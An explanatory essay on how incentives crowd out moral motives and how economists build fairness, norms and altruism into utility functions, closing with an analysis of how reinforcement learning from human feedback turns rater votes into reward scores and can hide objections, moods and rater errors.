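Etzioni complains that economists can invent a rational explanation for any behaviour after the fact. The story about the mild owner did come after the data, but so did the three norms. Unlike a tautology, it could be wrong, because it predicts that lateness will not rise if parents know the owner may still exclude their child. The French result fits that prediction, but it also fits several others.

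People can also infer from an incentive what the person behind it thinks of them. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days. The number of firefighters calling in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day increased tenfold, and the commissioner responded by cancelling their holiday bonuses. The following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that the new system angered many firefighters, who then abused it or stopped coming to work when they were unwell. The lost bonuses may have angered them just as much. In the Swiss survey, residents might reasonably have suspected that a government offering a lot of money knew of some danger at the site.

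### Payment and reputation

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole develop a theory in which a reward makes it harder to tell why someone did a good deed. The people in their model differ in how altruistic and how greedy they are, and they care about their reputation or self-respect.

Suppose 100 people in a town give blood without payment, and their neighbours assume they are all generous. One donor values this reputation at £30. The blood service then starts paying £10, and 100 people who only want the money join in. A neighbour who sees her at the clinic now thinks there is an even chance that she is generous. If that halves the value of her reputation, she loses £15 and gains £10, so she may stop giving. Each generous donor who leaves makes neighbours less likely to think the remaining donors are generous. The town ends up with less blood if more people leave than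 join.

Nobody's values change in this explanation. A payment can undermine self-respect in the same way if it makes a donor who is unsure of her own motives wonder whether she is giving for the money. Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst (2004) reach a similar result in *The Price of a Price*, with a model of altruists and egoists who all want social approval. In their model, withdrawing the incentive does not restore the norm and may reduce contributions further, which would help explain why lateness stayed high during the last four weeks in Haifa, after the fine was removed.

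### Telling the explanations apart

The stories about the mild owner, the dangerous site and the donor's reputation are all rational-choice explanations. In each, people's preferences stay the same, and the incentive changes what they believe or what others believe about them. The idea that a fine turns a favour into a purchase is different, because in that account the fine changes how wrong it seems to be late. A theorist could still include this in the utility function as a moral disutility of lateness that disappears when there is a fine.

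Researchers could separate these explanations by controlling what people can learn. If parents knew that the centres had drawn lots to decide which would charge a fine, they could infer nothing about the owner from it, and a rise in lateness would favour the price explanation. If reputation is the explanation, a secret payment should do less harm than a public one, though it could still damage the donor's self-respect. One existing experiment is hard to explain by either reputation or bad news. Children under two eagerly helped an adult to reach an object, but after the researchers had rewarded them with a toy, they helped 40 per cent less often. Children that young were probably not protecting their reputations, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think it more likely that a reward turns something a child does freely into something she does to comply.

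Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 economic experiments and judged that 49 per cent were consistent with an incentive changing how people saw the situation, as the price explanation suggests. Information about whoever imposed the incentive could explain 29 per cent, and resentment of control 25 per cent. Some experiments fit more than one explanation, and few researchers had set out to distinguish them, so these figures are a poor guide to which cause matters most. In 31 per cent of the studies, incentives strengthened social motives, for example when group members paid to fine those who did not contribute.

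Nearly all these experiments involve sharing or cooperation, where there are moral motives to crowd out, so they imply much less about what people buy in a shop. But crowding out can also occur in paid work. *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding Out of Nonmonetary Motives* reports a field experiment that observed the same workers under different conditions and found crowding out even with strong financial incentives, although a minority of workers said the incentives had increased their motivation.

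### A preference measured under one incentive

Suppose an economist correctly measures the motive of the parent in the small model as 5 before there is any fine. If he assumes additivity, he will predict a total motive of 7 under a fine of 2, when it will actually be 4. If he instead first measured her motive under the fine, he would subtract 2 from 4 and predict a moral motive of only 2 without the fine, when it would actually be 5. His measurements are accurate, but each holds only for the incentive under which he made it.

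The Swiss survey presents the same difficulty. Residents were judging a site as a civic duty in one case and a site in return for money in the other, so neither 51 nor 25 per cent is the real level of acceptance. Economists can treat these as different options and keep the rankings consistent, just as they can list "the last apple" separately. But they then cannot use answers about the unpaid site to predict answers about the paid one.

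Removing the incentive does not necessarily bring the old preference back. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate this with their own diet, which has included more pasta since they both moved to Italy. If they return to potatoes and arepas when they go home, their taste depended on where they were, but if they keep eating pasta, living in Italy has changed it. The Haifa parents kept arriving late for the four weeks after the fine ended, which would fit a lasting change in their values. It would fit equally well if they had only learned that the owner was lenient.

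## The rational-choice reply: putting morality into the utility function

A defender of rational choice can accept all the findings about fines, refused offers and returned wallets. She would say that economists should add what they left out of the utility function, such as a dislike of unfairness or the pleasure of giving. Economists have defended this method in general terms and tested whether moral choices are consistent enough for it to work. They have also proposed specific utility functions, which later experiments could contradict.

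### Stable tastes and changing prices

The boldest defence treats apparent changes in what people value as responses to cost. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists assume tastes are stable over time and similar across people. When behaviour differs, the economist should look for a difference in prices or incomes, and keep looking if none is obvious. They thought that "her tastes changed" explains very little, because one can say it about any behaviour. An explanation based on prices must fit the rule that people take less of something when it costs them more.

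Their first example is music. The more good music people hear, the more they tend to want, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker suggest that people want the appreciation of music, which they produce from listening time and the skill they gained from past listening. A novice might need an hour to get one unit of appreciation, and an experienced listener half an hour. The experienced listener may then choose more appreciation because each unit takes her less time, although her taste for it is the same as the novice's.

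Heroin works the other way, because past use makes each dose less effective. Suppose a user once needed one dose per unit of euphoria and wanted ten units. Now she needs two doses per unit and wants only eight, so her use has risen from 10 doses to 16 even though she gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker use this account to predict that a tax on heroin will have little effect on how much addicts take, while a tax on something people learn to enjoy will have a larger effect.

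Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, extends the approach to morality by treating virtue as human capital, like a skill. An honest shopkeeper might have the same tastes as a dishonest one but find temptation easier to resist because she has had more practice. This is a reasonable description of moral habits, but unless someone can measure the skill, saying she has more virtue explains no more than saying she has different tastes. Stigler and Becker accepted that nobody could prove their hypothesis directly and asked economists to judge it by how useful its predictions were.

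### A theory about choices alone

Other defenders argue that evidence about what goes on in people's minds cannot refute an economic theory. The best-known statement of this view is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had circulated several years earlier. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) find three claims in the essay: that only evidence about choices should count for or against an economic theory; that a theory's content is what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications are one theory; and that a theory should ideally describe people's choices as the maximisation of something.

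On this view, brain scans of people considering low offers in the ultimatum game have no bearing on a theory about which offers they will refuse. If the theory predicts the refusals correctly, it doesn't matter whether anger or calculation produced them. Experiments like the one with the lost wallets are still relevant, since they record what people do. In a passage that Noahpinion (2015) quotes, Gul and Pesendorfer distinguish brain evidence from experiments that challenge economists' assumptions about behaviour, and they recognise that economists commonly get ideas from psychology.

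The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), argues that economics and psychology share much of their subject matter, so results in one can contradict results in the other. He agrees that this can't happen when two fields study completely different things, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

Dietrich and List add that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots, for example, but their theories are also about how people lived. Economists can likewise use choices as evidence of beliefs and desires, and use other evidence when it becomes available. Dietrich and List do share Gul and Pesendorfer's concern that economists should not try to reduce decisions to the physiology of the brain. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other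 than choices, because no procedure for observing choices could reveal everything in its theories.

Gul and Pesendorfer are right that a brain scan cannot refute a theory that only predicts refusals. But we also can't learn anything about anyone's welfare from such a theory. Evidence about motives can also help us decide which theory to trust when two theories fit every choice observed so far but predict different choices next.

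### Whether giving is consistent

Economists can test whether any utility function fits a person's choices before looking for the right one. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people's gifts to a stranger meet the consistency conditions that economists apply to shopping. GARP is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a relative of the weak axiom that covers chains of choices as well as pairs. If a person's choices satisfy it, some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

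176 students on economics courses each divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous student under eight or eleven different sets of terms. A token might be worth 1 point if kept and 3 if passed on, or the reverse. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the researchers chose one of each student's decisions at random and carried it out. Varying the terms changed the price of generosity, which is the amount a student gave up for each cent the other received.

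Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth 1 point to her if she keeps it and 3 to another person if she passes it on. She keeps them all, so she gets 40 points and the other person gets none. When each token is instead worth 3 points to her and 1 to the other person, she passes them all on, so she gets none and the other person gets 40. In the first case, she could have passed on 14 tokens, leaving her with 26 points and the other person with 42, which is better for both than the result she chose in the second case. In the second case, she could have kept 14 tokens, giving her 42 points and the other person 26, which is better for both than the result she chose in the first. No utility function that rises with both people's points can fit both choices.

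Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the consistency conditions, and only three did so by more than a small margin. The test was demanding. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78 per cent violated the conditions with eight sets of terms and 95 per cent with eleven. Artificial students, made by mixing the choices of real ones, produced almost as many violations, so the real students were consistent individually rather than as a group. Andreoni and Miller also cite an earlier study of choices among eight goods, including Coca-Cola and video games, in which 95 per cent of subjects violated GARP. Those choices were more complicated, but people don't seem less consistent when they give than when they shop.

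The students' choices varied widely. Forty kept everything, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more from it. The rest fell in between. Because all the students faced similar terms, these differences are hard to reconcile with Stigler and Becker's suggestion that tastes vary little between people, unless past experience had made generosity easier for some students than for others.

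Andreoni and Miller conclude that "altruism is rational". They have shown this for the minimal version of rational choice, in a fixed setting where the students made simple decisions about money. The 25 students who always equalised the payments fit the function

U = min(own payment, other's payment)

perfectly. But someone who thought it her duty to split equally, and would have been happier keeping the money, would fit it just as well. The experiment therefore answers anyone who thinks that moral motives make people's choices chaotic. It doesn't answer Sen, whose committed person may follow her principles with complete consistency.

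### Five ways to write down a conscience

James Andreoni had proposed one of the simplest moral utility functions in 1990. He suggested that people who give to charity enjoy the act of giving, which he called a warm glow, as well as valuing what the charity does. In his model a donor's utility is

U(x, G, g)

where x is what she spends on herself, G is the charity's total income and g is her own gift. Without the last term, she would not care who gave the money. If the government taxed her £10 and passed it to a shelter to which she already gave £50, she would cut her gift to £40. That would leave her and the shelter exactly as they were, which is the result she had chosen before. If she also values the glow, she will cut her gift by less than £10. Andreoni proposed the model partly because government grants usually reduce private gifts by much less than the full amount.

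A model of fairness has to explain why people sometimes pay to make someone else poorer. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that people dislike having less than others and, to a smaller extent, dislike having more. For two people, the utility of someone who gets x while the other gets y is

U = x − a × (y − x) if she has less

U = x − b × (x − y) if she has more

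where a measures envy and b measures something like guilt at being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt require b to be no larger than a, and to lie between 0 and 1. If b were 1, she would be willing to throw away a dollar merely to reduce her lead.

In an ultimatum game over $10, a responder who accepts an offer of s, where s is less than 5, has 10 − 2s less than the proposer. Accepting is worth s − a(10 − 2s) to her, and refusing is worth nothing, since both players then get nothing. She refuses if

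s < 10a / (1 + 2a)

With a = 1 she refuses anything below $3.33. With a = 4 the threshold is $4.44, and it stays below $5 however envious she is. One session of Andreoni and Miller's experiment provides independent evidence of envy. Students in that session could shrink both their own payment and the other person's, and eight of 34 did so at least once, usually when the other person was due to get more.

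The same function explains why fair-minded people can behave selfishly in a market. If several proposers compete for one responder's agreement, she may end up with nearly all the money. A proposer who hates that result gains nothing by holding back, because a rival will make the deal and he will still be behind. Fehr and Schmidt could explain both equal splits in bargaining and very unequal ones in competitive markets without assuming that people's values change between the two.

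Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber took a different approach in 2013 and gave people utility from following social norms. In their model, the value of an action is

u(action) = V(money) + γ × N(action)

where N is how appropriate people think the action is and γ is how much the chooser cares. To measure N, they paid other participants for rating actions in the way that most of their fellow participants did, so the ratings do not depend on the behaviour that the model has to explain.

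They compared two versions of a game in which one person divides $10. In the first, she starts with all the money and may give some away. In the second, each person starts with $5, and she may give or take. Keeping everything in the first version and taking everything in the second both leave her with $10, but people rated taking as worse. Suppose an even split has a rating of 1, keeping everything −0.5 and taking everything −0.9. If V is the number of dollars she ends up with, she splits the money evenly in the first version when γ exceeds 3.33, and in the second when it exceeds 2.63. Someone with a γ of 3 would therefore keep all $10 in the first version but split it evenly in the second. People did share more in the second version, which a function of final payments alone cannot explain.

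Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a partly Kantian agent in 2013, after Kant's idea that one should act as one could wish everyone to act. Her utility is

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is what she gets if she does x and the other person does y, and π(x, x) is what she would get if the other person did the same as she does. In the game with the drainage ditch, Ana compares what everyone's clearing would give her, which is 3, with what everyone's skipping would give her, which is 1. She always loses 1 by clearing, so she clears when 3κ exceeds (1 − κ) + κ, or when κ exceeds one third.

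Sympathy had the same threshold in that game, so we need a different game to separate the two motives. Suppose one person's work is enough to clear the ditch. A clear ditch is worth 4 to each farmer, a blocked ditch is worth nothing, and a day's work reduces a farmer's payoff by 1. If Ana expects Ben to clear the ditch, helping him would take up her day and do him no good, so she stays at home however much she sympathizes with him. A Kantian Ana gets 3 by turning up and 4(1 − κ) by staying at home, so she turns up if κ exceeds one quarter. Although this seems a waste of a day, her reasoning resembles that of people who vote in elections they know won't be close, because they ask what would happen if everyone stayed at home.

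Finally, some models allow the wording of an action to matter. Valerio Capraro, Joseph Halpern and Matjaž Perc reviewed these models in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2024) and argued that behavioural economists need utility functions that depend on descriptions as well as payments, because people respond to moral words. For example, people are less willing to "steal" money in an experiment than to choose the same payments under a milder name. A simple version would add a term m(d) for the description d. Theorists would then have to find out in advance which words carry moral weight for whom. Otherwise, they could explain any difference between two experiments by a difference in their instructions.

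### Offers made by a machine

Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not depend on who made an offer. A responder with a = 1 should refuse $2 whether a person, a computer or a roulette wheel chose the split. Blount (1995) tested this in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* and found that people were more willing to accept small offers from a random device than from a person. The formula cannot explain that difference if the responder's envy stays the same.

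Fehr and Schmidt knew that intentions mattered but left them out of their formula to keep it simple, noting that Matthew Rabin had already included them in his. Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* assumes that people like to help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. His formula multiplies how kind a person is to the other player by how kind she believes the other player is to her. The product is positive when both are kind or both are unkind, so she gains utility by returning unkindness. The model fits Blount's result better, because a machine can't be unkind. But it is hard to use, since her utility depends on her beliefs about the other player's intentions, and it covers only two-player games, which excludes markets.

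In *When Fairness Matters*, Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak (2023) ran an ultimatum game in which people chose some offers and a lottery set the others. Responders were more likely to refuse unequal offers in both cases. If they cared only about intentions, they should have accepted whatever the lottery gave them. Both inequality and intentions seem to matter, so a model needs terms for each.

The model of a partly Kantian agent fits the results less well than either. Refusing an offer destroys money, and she would be no better off if everyone refused, so the model predicts that she will accept even an insulting offer from a person. Andreoni's donor also has no reason to refuse, unless she gets a warm glow from punishing people. Krupka and Weber's model can fit the results if people think it more appropriate to refuse a greedy person's offer than a low offer set by chance. Researchers would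 have to collect ratings of appropriateness before counting this as a success.

The impunity game is another test of Fehr and Schmidt's model. Refusing an offer in this game costs the proposer nothing, so it only puts the responder further behind. Under their formula, accepting an unequal offer of s gives the responder s(1 + a) more utility than refusing it, so nobody should refuse. This prediction fits the experiment by Buskens and colleagues fairly well, but it fits badly with experiments in which refusals were common.

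### Choosing not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) found a result that is hard for a much wider range of models. They first asked 19 people to choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for another person, and $5 for each. Fourteen chose the equal payments. For another group, they hid what the other person would get. There were two equally likely versions of the game:

| | Option A: chooser, other | Option B: chooser, other |
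|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | $6, $1 | $5, $5 |
| Version 2 | $6, $5 | $5, $1 |

The chooser knew that A would always pay her a dollar more. She could click a button, at no cost, to find out which version she was in. Of 32 people, 14 chose not to look. Among the 16 who were in version 1, ten chose A and left the other person with $1.

Suppose someone dislikes being ahead with a weight of b = 0.4. In version 1, option A is worth 6 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 to her and option B is worth 5. In version 2, A is worth 5.6 and B is worth 3.4. If she looks, she can take B in the first version and A in the second, and she averages 5.3. If she takes A without looking, she averages 4.8. She should therefore look, and so should anyone whose b is high enough that they would choose the equal payments if they knew what the payments were.

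This holds for other utility functions besides Fehr and Schmidt's. A person who maximises expected utility and cares only about what each person gets can never lose by accepting free information, since she can always ignore it. A Kantian agent who would have chosen the equal payments should also look, because she would want other people to look before deciding for her. None of these models can explain why so many people who might have been generous preferred not to find out.

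The result also separates two motives that seem interchangeable. Suppose one woman gets a glow worth $2 from knowingly choosing the equal payments, and another feels guilt worth $2 if she knowingly leaves someone with $1. Both choose B in the open version of the game, so that version can't distinguish them. In the hidden version, the first woman averages (7 + 6)/2 = 6.5 by looking and 6 by not looking, so she looks. The second averages (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5 by looking. If ignorance spares her the guilt, she does better by taking A without looking, which gives her 6.

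A utility function can therefore accommodate wilful ignorance if it depends on what the chooser knows as well as on who gets what. Bénabou and Tirole's theory that people guard their self-respect meets this condition, because the chooser learns less about her own character by not looking than by knowingly choosing A. A norm-based model can also explain the behaviour if people judge ignorance less harshly than deliberate selfishness. The original groups were small, and some people may have skipped the button out of haste. But Linh Vu and colleagues found in a 2023 meta-analysis of similar experiments that about 40 per cent of people avoided the information, so the behaviour itself seems well established.

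### Whether the theory forbids anything

Critics of rational choice object that whenever people do something unexpected, economists add to the utility function whatever would have made it worthwhile. In his 2011 article on behavioural economics, Etzioni mentions an argument about a man who has never drunk wine and does not intend to, but suddenly buys a bottle. According to the argument, the purchase must have been rational because otherwise he would not have made it. If the purchase is the only evidence of his preference, then saying he bought the wine because he preferred to only restates that he bought it.

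Etzioni points out that George Stigler, a leading defender of the method, had admitted the problem in 1966. Stigler wrote that someone can always find a reason for whatever people do, and that this turns utility "into a tautology". In his 1977 article with Becker, he tried to avoid the problem by ruling out changes in tastes as an explanation for behaviour.

The charge is correct about the bare claim that people maximise something, but not about a particular function whose numbers an economist has fixed beforehand. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that people will treat machines like people, and Blount's subjects didn't. The formula also fails in the dictator game, where the other person cannot refuse. Someone who gives away g of her $10, up to $5, has a utility of 10(1 − b) + (2b − 1)g, where b measures her dislike of being ahead. She should give nothing if b is below one half and exactly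 $5 if it is above. Many people give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt conceded that some people's dislike of being ahead must follow a more complicated curve.

A fixed utility function can also fit behaviour in more than one game. Andreoni and Miller used the preferences they had measured to estimate how often people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma they had run years earlier. Their estimate was 6 to 22 per cent, and the actual figure was 20 per cent. The range is too wide for this to be a severe test, but an estimate based on one game could easily have been wrong about another.

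The results with machine-made offers and hidden payments don't contradict the norm-based model, but they give it little support, largely because it makes no prediction until someone has measured what people think appropriate. Once researchers have those ratings, the same γ should explain a person's behaviour in both games. If they need a new γ for each game, the model only redescribes what she did. The same applies to the envy weight. Lowering a from 1 to 0.25 for a machine's offers would reduce the threshold from $3.33 to $1.67, which could bring Fehr and Schmidt's formula closer to Blount's result. But this change would explain the result only if the lower weight also predicted how the same people responded to bad luck elsewhere.

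### Norms as taxes

Economists can avoid inventing a new motive for each act by treating social norms as part of its price. In a passage that Etzioni quotes, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that norms help determine the cost of an action, and so work like taxes or subsidies. If a woman's neighbours disapprove of littering, dropping a wrapper costs her something, as a fine would. Her calculation may be selfish, so the economist need not assume that she has any moral motive.

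Etzioni agrees that people sometimes calculate in this way, but he argues that norms also affect people "below the radar screen", through upbringing, persuasion and leadership. Someone whose parents taught her that debt is shameful may save all her life without comparing the shame with the interest she earns. Etzioni also doubts that people who do calculate will get the answer right, since the biases that distort their other decisions will distort this one. That second point does little to weaken Sunstein's argument, because people often misjudge ordinary taxes too, and the taxes still affect what they do.

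The analogy between a norm and a charge is more useful for the predictions that follow from it. If a woman minds the disapproval she would get for littering as much as losing £5, she should be willing to litter in public for a little over £5, and a real fine should simply add to the deterrent. If a fine instead weakens her moral motive, the norm was not working like a separate charge.

The tax analogy is less informative about someone who has internalised the norm. An economist can describe her restraint as a tax she imposes on herself. But unless researchers ask her about this tax first, they can infer it only from her behaviour, whereas they can observe and vary her neighbours' disapproval.

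### Where a richer function helps

Adding moral concerns to the utility function most clearly improves its predictions about fairness and generosity. A measured dislike of inequality and unkindness can predict who will refuse a low offer, how often, and what will happen when proposers have to compete. People give more when giving costs them less, and most do so consistently enough for an economist to forecast it. The function can also include sympathy, as well as crowding out when it results from a change in people's beliefs.

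In other cases the richer utility function only redescribes what people did. Treating the last apple as a separate option does not let us predict whether the guest will take the last biscuit. Ranking a peace deal lower once it includes money does not explain why a symbolic concession made the absolutists less angry.

Commitment in Sen's sense is also easier to represent than to explain. A theorist can assume that the nurse gets enough satisfaction from doing her duty to outweigh £5,000 a year, but Osmani finds this inadequate because people often value a commitment beyond any satisfaction they get from keeping it. If he is right, the theorist can still use the function to predict that she will stay, but not to measure how well off she is.

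Incidental emotions are hard to include in a utility function, even one meant only to describe choices, and so are options that people never consider. If the daughter gives "leave him to manage" a very low score, a large enough change in costs should make her choose it, but if she has never thought of it, the change may have no effect until somebody mentions it.

A person may also have no complete ranking of her options for a utility function to represent. Osmani explains that Sen distinguishes the best option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any other available option. Someone who cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more living to sixty can reasonably choose either, since both are maximal. Giving the two options equal numbers would imply that she is indifferent between them, so one extra book for the readers should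 make her prefer that option. If she still cannot rank them, assigning a single number to each option cannot represent her preferences.

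## What training on human feedback assumes about people

Economists usually fit a utility function to people's choices to predict what they will choose. Developers of AI systems fit a similar function to people's choices, then train a system to score as high as possible on it. Anything the function leaves out about the people who made the choices can therefore affect what the system does.

### From votes to scores

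*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into three stages. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. Next they ask raters which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use the results to train a separate reward model that can score any answer. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for changing it too much.

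To turn votes into scores, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If A scores 1 higher, it wins 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, 88 per cent. Developers use the formula in reverse to find the scores that best fit the votes. For a single pair, the best-fitting gap in scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's.

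The formula is a special case of the Boltzmann model, named after a distribution in physics. In this model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility of the option)

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. With two options and β set to 1, the Boltzmann model becomes the Bradley-Terry formula, with scores in place of utilities. The votes can't reveal β by themselves. Raters who choose A 73 per cent of the time might be fairly careful people who see a gap of 1, or careless people (with a β of one half) who see a gap of 2.

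The model assumes that each answer has a position on one scale. If people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C equally often, they must choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. The model also assumes that adding a third option doesn't change the odds of choosing A over B. The guest who takes an apple when there are two but leaves the last one breaks this rule.

Training on human feedback also assumes that raters err at random. They are expected to choose the worse answer sometimes, especially when the two are close in quality, but not to share a bias. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's errors are often systematic, for example when the wording of a choice affects which option they pick.

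As long as the scores are finite, the formula also gives every answer some chance of being chosen over any other. A rater with a protected value would never choose a particular answer, whatever the alternative, and the formula could represent that only with an infinite gap between scores.

### How a veto disappears

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a recent air crash. One answer tells a joke and the other politely declines. Of 100 raters, 20 think it is wrong to joke about the victims and always reject the joke. The other 80 find it funny and choose it 90 per cent of the time. The joke gets 0.8 × 90 = 72 per cent of the votes, so the gap in its favour is

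ln(0.72 / 0.28) ≈ 0.94

The gap would be the same if all 100 raters mildly preferred the joke and each chose it 72 per cent of the time, so one cannot tell from the score whether anyone objected on principle.

Training can then make the joke more common than the votes would suggest. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the original model. If that model told the joke half the time, the results would be:

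| Penalty λ | How often the trained system tells the joke |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 99% |

Any majority vote would overrule the 20 objectors, and perhaps it should. But developers who keep only the pooled votes can't see the objection, so they can't decide whether to overrule it. Averaging each rater's gap would cause the opposite problem, because the 20 infinite gaps would determine the average regardless of the other raters, as the one resident who named no price did in the survey about the local wood.

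Selecting raters who agree with each other could remove the objectors altogether. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose raters with a high rate of agreement, 76 per cent, when it trained GPT-3. In the joke example, an objector would agree with another randomly chosen rater only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for one of the other 80. A company that screened raters on questions like this one would probably drop most of the objectors, and nearly all the remaining raters would like the joke.

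Raters may also disagree because they understand the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Clearer instructions could resolve that disagreement, but the 20 objectors would still object to the joke.

### Moods and unstable judgements

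An incidental emotion can also change the votes. Suppose calm raters are equally likely to choose a sympathetic answer or a blunt one, but a fifth of the votes come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic one. The sympathetic answer then gets 50 + 0.2 × 15 = 53 per cent of the votes, which implies a reward gap of about 0.12. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.1), a system that gave each answer half the time before training would give the sympathetic one about 77 per cent of the time afterwards.

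If some moods led raters to favour sympathy and others led them to favour bluntness to the same extent, the effects would largely cancel out. But raters who work for the same contractor may have similar hours, pay and upsetting material to read, so strain could push many of them the same way. Collecting more votes under the same conditions would not remove this shift and might not make it much easier to measure, because raters who share those conditions tend to vote alike. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

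Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and have no data from raters to test it. Most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate violent or abusive content, and much less concerns people who compare a chatbot's answers. The direction of any effect is also uncertain, since the results of experiments on moods and risk conflict. Developers who hold the records could check whether raters' choices drift during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts. If the choices stay stable after developers account for changes in topic and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less plausible.

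There is better evidence that raters' judgements are unstable, whatever the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two existing datasets in which people had scored answers or prompts from 0 to 100. In one, they found 44 cases where the same person's scores for identical answers to identical prompts differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the other dataset, people judged how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

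These inconsistencies did not cancel out. People less consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The remaining verdicts weren't necessarily better, because someone who calls every prompt extremely harmful is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether removing such people would improve a reward model. Scores out of 100 may also vary more than choices between two answers, since a rater can forget how she used the scale and still know which answer she prefers.

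Choices between two answers have a similar weakness. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which raters failed to notice that researchers had swapped their preferences. The instability carried over to reward models trained on the resulting labels, but standard measures of the models' quality showed no visible change.

### Separating what people want from how they err

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even an observer who can predict everything a person will do can't use behaviour alone to separate that person's preferences from their errors and correct for the errors.

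They describe a person with two parts. A reward function represents what he wants, and a planner turns those wants into behaviour, complete with any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. If a man smokes every morning, for example, all these descriptions fit:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To smoke | He does what he wants most |
| To give up | He gives in to his craving |
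| To give up | He always does what he wants least |
| Nothing in particular | He smokes whatever he wants |

Such alternatives always exist, because for any behaviour we can imagine a planner that produces it regardless of the reward function. Paired with any reward function, this planner fits everything the person does. So without some assumption about the planner, the person's behaviour is compatible with every possible set of wants.

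This is more serious than being free to choose the end points of a utility scale, because that choice never affects which option comes first. In the smoker's case, one description implies that an assistant should bring him cigarettes and another that it should hide them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an assistant does, under at least one possible reward function it will lose at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

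Some of these descriptions are absurd, but choosing the simplest one that fits wouldn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any description that fits must be able to generate the man's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. A program only slightly longer than that can produce a description in which he smokes regardless of what he wants, or one in which he wants to do exactly what he does and does it.

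A believable description of a person needs more detail, such as how far irrelevant numbers influence what he would pay for wine and whether they influence what he would pay for chocolate by the same amount. Simplicity therefore favours the wrong descriptions. It also can't distinguish the right description from its opposite, in which he wants the reverse of everything and always chooses what he wants least, because reversing both his wants and his way of choosing adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

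This argument's results about simple descriptions depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which any chosen description was the shortest. The argument also conjectures that a believable description must be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture by noting that people disagree about which choices are rational, even in Allais's lotteries, so choosing one description takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

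The same problem arises with votes. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a plain one 60 per cent of the time, a gap of about 0.4. Here are three explanations:

- They prefer the flattering answer by 0.4 and make only random errors.
- They value both answers equally, but flattery misleads them by 0.4.
- They prefer the plain answer by 0.5, but flattery misleads them by 0.9.

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that errors are random, so using it means accepting the first explanation. More votes of the same kind would make the 0.4 figure more precise but would not show which explanation is right. Asking the raters whether they like flattery would help only if the developers assumed that people answer such questions accurately, because answers, like votes, are behavior that has to be interpreted.

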